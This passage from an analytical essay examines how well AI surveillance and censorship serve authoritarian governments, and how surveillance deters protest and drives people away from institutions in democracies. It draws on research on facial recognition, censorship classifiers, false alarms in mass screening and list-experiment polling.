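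It looks unlikely that the pattern arises because better-governed places both buy more AI and have less unrest, since AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services did not significantly weaken the effect of the weather. The estimate for software alone is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. For software and cameras together, β₁ is positive (0.25), so in average weather a larger stock went with slightly more unrest, perhaps because agencies were buying where trouble was growing. The study is good evidence that the technology weakens the response to a trigger, but it does not estimate how much protest the technology prevents overall.

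A fall in protests after police adopt facial recognition does not show what people thought. Police may have used the software to find organisers, or the cameras may have frightened people into staying at home, and discontent could have stayed the same in both cases. Facial recognition can suppress protest without honest data about opinions, because police only need to know who was in the street.

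Other governments evidently expect surveillance AI to work, though what they get may differ from what they hoped for. Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, identified 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI, with China the largest exporter (250 deals) and the United States second (215). Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest.

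### When deterrence is the purpose

*AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney on Schneier on Security, says of AI surveillance that "the chilling effects are the point." Schneier and Penney quote Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, who predicted that "citizens will be on their best behavior" because of constant recording and reporting. They also describe Lao Duan, a Chinese man who could not repay his loans after losing his job. When he visited Beijing, a camera system recognised him at a major junction and displayed his face, name and identity number on a large screen, labelling him untrustworthy. Although the display could not get him another job, it gave everyone at the junction a reason to pay their debts.

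A government that only wants deterrence can accept poor data. One reader replied to Farrell that China's communist government has held power since 1949 with the help of informers and local officials' reports, and does not need especially good data on what people think. This is a fair objection to the view that bad information topples governments, but bad information can kill people even when the government survives. In the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on those figures, and tens of millions of people starved while the party stayed in power.

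Deterrence can also serve aims that most citizens share. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas, 2019) pooled 40 years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras compared with places without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. When a camera makes a thief leave parked cars alone, it achieves its purpose, provided that he doesn't steal somewhere else instead.

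### What a censor's model cannot learn

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, take the opposite view to Harari. As Farrell summarises it, authoritarian governments have always struggled to produce good data, because officials whose careers depend on a figure will manipulate it. Machine learning cannot fix this political problem, and it adds another. If a model sends police to one district, they will record more offences there, and the next model will rate that district as more dangerous. Such errors occur in democracies too, but their journalists, courts and opposition parties are freer to expose them. Farrell admits that the essay's bold arguments were only "plausibility claims".

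Eddie Yang, whose work on self-censored training text appeared in the previous section, tested a similar argument on censorship in China. A model needs examples of forbidden posts to recognise new ones. If 1 per cent of a million posts criticise the government, a developer has 10,000 examples. If nine in ten critics stay silent, the developer has only 1,000. Many of those may be mild or coded because their authors were also being careful, so the model learns to recognise cautious criticism.

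Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and a model that a Chinese social media company had built to score posts for political sensitivity. Farrell says this let him approximate the methods of real censors. Yang found that AI censored less accurately where there had previously been more censorship and repression. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) adds that the loss of accuracy was greater in times of crisis, when people write things they had kept to themselves.

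Yang then tried two remedies. More data from the Chinese platform barely improved the model, because it lacked the same kinds of post. Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly, because they contained the political language that users in China avoid. Free speech abroad can therefore help a government suppress speech at home. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the latest version of the paper, keeps these findings but renames the problem from the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" to the "authoritarian data problem".

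The experiment measures how well AI can find posts to delete, a narrower task than working out what the population believes. The most heavily censored topics and periods also differ from others in ways that could make posts harder to classify. Another reader of Farrell's essay disputed the assumption that people reveal their true preferences in a crisis. The conformity account supports this doubt, since people may copy a protesting crowd as they copied a silent one. But a censor who wants to stop the posts has the same problem whether or not people mean what they post.

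A commercial product shows a similar weakness. *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025), a separate paper from the facial recognition study with the same main title, examined an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. Cao, Li and Yue concluded that the system's main strength is profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, which supports other forms of control. A system that misjudges many individual posts could still pick out the users whose posts deserve a closer look.

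Human censors also make up for what the models miss. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) describes a division of labour in which AI scans and filters posts and people decide the ambiguous cases. Law finds hope in this arrangement because "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read", but one of his own examples is less encouraging. In September 2025 microphones at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user who joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality found that the message had disappeared from his phone and never reached the colleague. Another user tried the same phrase with the same result. Hardly any earlier political posts can have been about this subject, so a model would have had little to learn from, but a censor can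 block a new phrase simply by adding it to a list.

Employing people is expensive, though. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, compared with an official military budget of 1,190 billion. He thinks it is unclear whether AI has since reduced the cost.

### False alarms and missed threats

A security agency that scans a whole population must decide how suspicious a person has to look before it acts. If it lowers that threshold, it catches more opponents but also accuses more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

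They give the example of a model that is 99 per cent accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a threat. Among a million people, the model flags 99 of the 100 threats and 9,999 innocent people, so about 1 per cent of the people it flags are threats. The other two rows of the table are hypothetical and show what happens when the agency moves the threshold.

| Threshold | Threats flagged | Threats missed | Innocent people flagged |
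|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 0 | 99,990 |
| As in the example | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| High | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Harari's essay describes a false alarm that happened in October 2017. A Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the words as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him when they discovered the mistake.

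Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in claiming that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If the model's error rate fell from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, it would flag about as many threats as innocent people. Even at 99 per cent accuracy, reviewers would need to examine only one person in a hundred. At half an hour for each alert, a country of a billion people would need about 2,800 reviewers working full-time for a year to check the alerts from a single scan. If the agency scanned everyone's messages every day and each scan produced new alerts, it would need about a million reviewers. False alarms are therefore much harder to manage in continuous monitoring than in an occasional check.

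An agency that mainly wants to deter may also tolerate false alarms more readily than missed threats. Surveillance deters opponents to the extent that speaking out is riskier than staying quiet. In the example, the difference in risk is 98 percentage points (99 minus 1). The low threshold reduces it only to 90, while the high one reduces it to 50. But using the low threshold means punishing nearly 100,000 innocent people in every million, which creates anger that this calculation leaves out and teaches people that obedience does not keep them safe.

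*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* uses China's pandemic health codes as its main example of the dilemma. An app gave people a green, yellow or red status, and red could confine them to their homes. Some people received red codes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, demonstrators in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government abruptly relaxed its rules, although it detained some demonstrators. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until a backlash forces it to loosen. But the depositors' red codes were an abuse by officials, and the demonstrators were protesting against three years of lockdowns as well as errors in an app.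 The episode therefore shows that automated control can provoke anger, but it is weak evidence about the effect of statistical error.

In Iran, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests across all 31 provinces, and the authorities put them down with live ammunition. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that threats of total surveillance are partly a bluff, and that the bluff fails when people see the system make mistakes. The defiance in Iran fits this argument, though nobody knows how many more women would have gone unveiled without the cameras.

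They accept that AI helps rulers identify people already on file, filter predictable content and sort leads for human review. The facial recognition study in China concerns the first of these tasks and Yang's experiment concerns a censor facing unfamiliar language, so both findings can be right.

### Can governments get round the problem?

Foreign data have the most direct evidence, because Yang tested them, but they also have limits. Law points out that people in China use coded expressions that seldom appear on Western platforms, and reports that in academic simulations, adding foreign data did not make up for the bias in the domestic data. Farrell notes that Chinese speakers abroad don't discuss the same things that people in China would if they were free to.

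Evidence also supports private polling, provided that respondents believe they are anonymous. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) used list experiments, in which some respondents see a few harmless statements and others see the same list with a sensitive statement added. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 2.0, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive one, although no individual has revealed an answer to it. Over 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with an estimated 50 to 70 per cent in the list experiments. If those estimates are right, at least two thirds of the people who did not support the party hid it when asked directly.

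A government could run such polls itself and estimate h instead of guessing it. It would learn how many people are discontented, which could help it decide whether to change a policy. But it could not use the polls to draw up a list of suspects without destroying the anonymity that made people answer honestly.

People don't adapt to covert surveillance until they discover it, but it can't deter them before then either. A government might use both open and covert surveillance, advertising its street cameras while keeping its infiltration of private groups secret. In a hypothetical scenario from Ball (2026), *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that build up a posting history for months and then join protesters' chat groups. Ball argues that the technology for this already exists. If protesters learned of one such persona, they would probably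 admit fewer strangers, as the Zimbabwean activists did because of human informers.

Ball, who worked on the *Guardian*'s Snowden stories, recalls that the NSA could show Congress only one result from its secret mass collection before 2013, an $8,500 donation to the Somali armed group al-Shabab. He thinks the agency had collected more than it could analyse. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people went and whom they met, from spying, which records what they said, and explains that AI can now spy on a whole population. The magazine *The Argument* points out that AI also makes the data governments already hold more useful.

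Governments can also rely on traces that are hard to fake, such as faces, journeys and payments. The facial recognition study is good evidence that this works for suppressing protest, although demonstrators in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers to interfere with cameras. Beliefs are much harder to infer from such traces. Harari imagines North Koreans wearing bracelets that measure their blood pressure and brain activity when they look at a picture of their leader. Even if the bracelet detected anger reliably, the wearer might be angry about having to wear it rather than angry with the leader. Even then, most alarms would be false in a country with few active opponents.

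Older censorship classifiers used labelled posts to learn what to delete, but a modern language model may need few local examples. It has already learned from an enormous amount of text, usually including uncensored Chinese from abroad, and can follow a written description of what to remove. In effect, it comes with the foreign data that helped in Yang's experiment. TechCrunch examined a leaked Chinese dataset intended for "public opinion work", which usually means censorship and propaganda. AI News reports that, judging by the dataset's prompts, the system appears to use a language model. Somebody has apparently tried this approach, but the leak does not show how well the system works in a crisis. *Automating Autocracy*, Yang's dissertation, includes experiments on open-source language models and concludes that authoritarian politics both enhance and limit AI's usefulness for repression.

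A government could undermine this solution by insisting on politically safe training text. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike with those trained on the Chinese Wikipedia. Word embeddings represent a word's meaning by the words that appear near it. The two sets linked democracy, freedom and collective action with very different adjectives. A censor needs a model that can recognise how critics use these words, so politically safe text may be poor training data for it.

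Language models cast more doubt on Yang's conclusion about censorship than on the wider point about learning. They may detect a new euphemism that the software he tested would have missed. They cannot read a complaint that a person never wrote, although they may guess at it from other things that person did.

### Surveillance and social change in democracies

Schneier and Penney expect AI surveillance to do its greatest long-term damage to democracy by discouraging the kind of defiance that changed attitudes to same-sex relationships and cannabis. They argue that in both cases many people came to accept the behaviour before the law changed.

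A hypothetical successor to the speed camera would enforce every rule, recognise the offender, issue a fine at once and add the offence to an official record. Such a system would deter people from being the first to break a rule. It would also distort the information available to legislators. If most people who use cannabis hide their use from cameras and databases, a politician who relies on the record will see little demand for reform.

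Schneier and Penney's conclusion that social progress "becomes impossible" goes further than their evidence. The movements they cite succeeded despite police surveillance and the threat of prison, and nobody has tested the prediction that AI makes a decisive difference. Strict enforcement might speed up some reforms. Many people tolerate an unpopular law because the police rarely apply it, and they might demand its repeal if every offence brought a fine. In democracies, secret ballots and anonymous surveys also let people express a view without giving their names. These are only a partial safeguard, because voters can choose only among proposals that somebody has dared to make in public.

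Ball thinks surveillance has left people unaffected because hardly anyone watched the footage, and that AI removes that protection. He describes a common reason to doubt that surveillance changes behaviour, which is that "the world largely shrugged" after the Snowden disclosures and life in London continues much as before although the city is full of cameras. If he is right, the calm of the past decade is weak evidence of how people will behave once software examines every recording and officials act on the results.

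Schneier and Penney want to ban facial recognition, limit tracking and how long anyone may keep the data, make rules against the most invasive uses of AI, and break up powerful alliances between governments and technology companies. Guillaud wishes he shared their confidence that such policies will succeed.

### People who avoid being recorded

Democratic governments also lose information when people avoid hospitals, benefit offices and the police for fear of where their records will go. In *Surveillance and System Avoidance*, Sarah Brayne (2014) used two large American surveys to show that people who had been stopped by police, arrested or imprisoned were less likely than others to deal with institutions that keep formal records, such as hospitals, banks, employers and schools. They were no less likely to take part in volunteer or religious groups, which keep few such records. A general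 withdrawal from society would have reduced both kinds of involvement. However, these people differ from others in many ways, and a survey cannot rule out every difference as a cause.

Stronger evidence comes from Secure Communities, a US immigration programme that spread county by county between 2008 and 2013. It automatically checked the fingerprints of everyone booked into a local jail against immigration records. Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang, in *Fear and the Safety Net*, found that Hispanic citizens became less likely to enrol for food assistance and health insurance where the programme operated, even though the government could not deport them. The declines were largest in households that mixed citizens with non-citizens, which suggests that people were protecting their relatives.

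Secure Communities also affected crime reporting. Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2024), in *Immigration Enforcement and Public Safety*, used a national survey that asks people about crimes against them, including those they did not report to the police. Under the programme, Hispanic victims reported a smaller share of the crimes against them, and more Hispanic people became victims. The total number of crimes reported to the police did not change, because the two effects offset each other.

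In a hypothetical neighbourhood with 100 crimes, victims report half of them, so the police record 50. If crimes rise to 125 and victims report only 40 per cent, the police still record 50. In the terms of the earlier equation, T has become worse and G has masked the change. A model trained on these records to allocate patrols would give the police no reason to send more officers there, even though crime had risen by a quarter.

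Population statistics are vulnerable in the same way, though the cause is harder to isolate. The US Census Bureau estimated that the 2020 census undercounted Hispanic residents by about 5 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent in 2010. The Trump administration's attempt to add a citizenship question may have frightened some people, even though the Supreme Court blocked it. But the pandemic also disrupted the count.

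None of these studies concerns modern AI, and people feared deportation or arrest more than the software that matched their fingerprints. The same fear could spread to more services if agencies use AI to link their databases, since a patient would then have to consider everyone who might see a hospital record. A government can limit the damage by keeping agencies that need to learn about people separate from those that enforce the law. American law, for example, forbids the Census Bureau from giving anyone's answers to the police or immigration officers. But people have to believe the separation will last, and the Bureau's history gives them reason to doubt it. During the Second World War, it supplied figures that helped the Army round up Japanese Americans.
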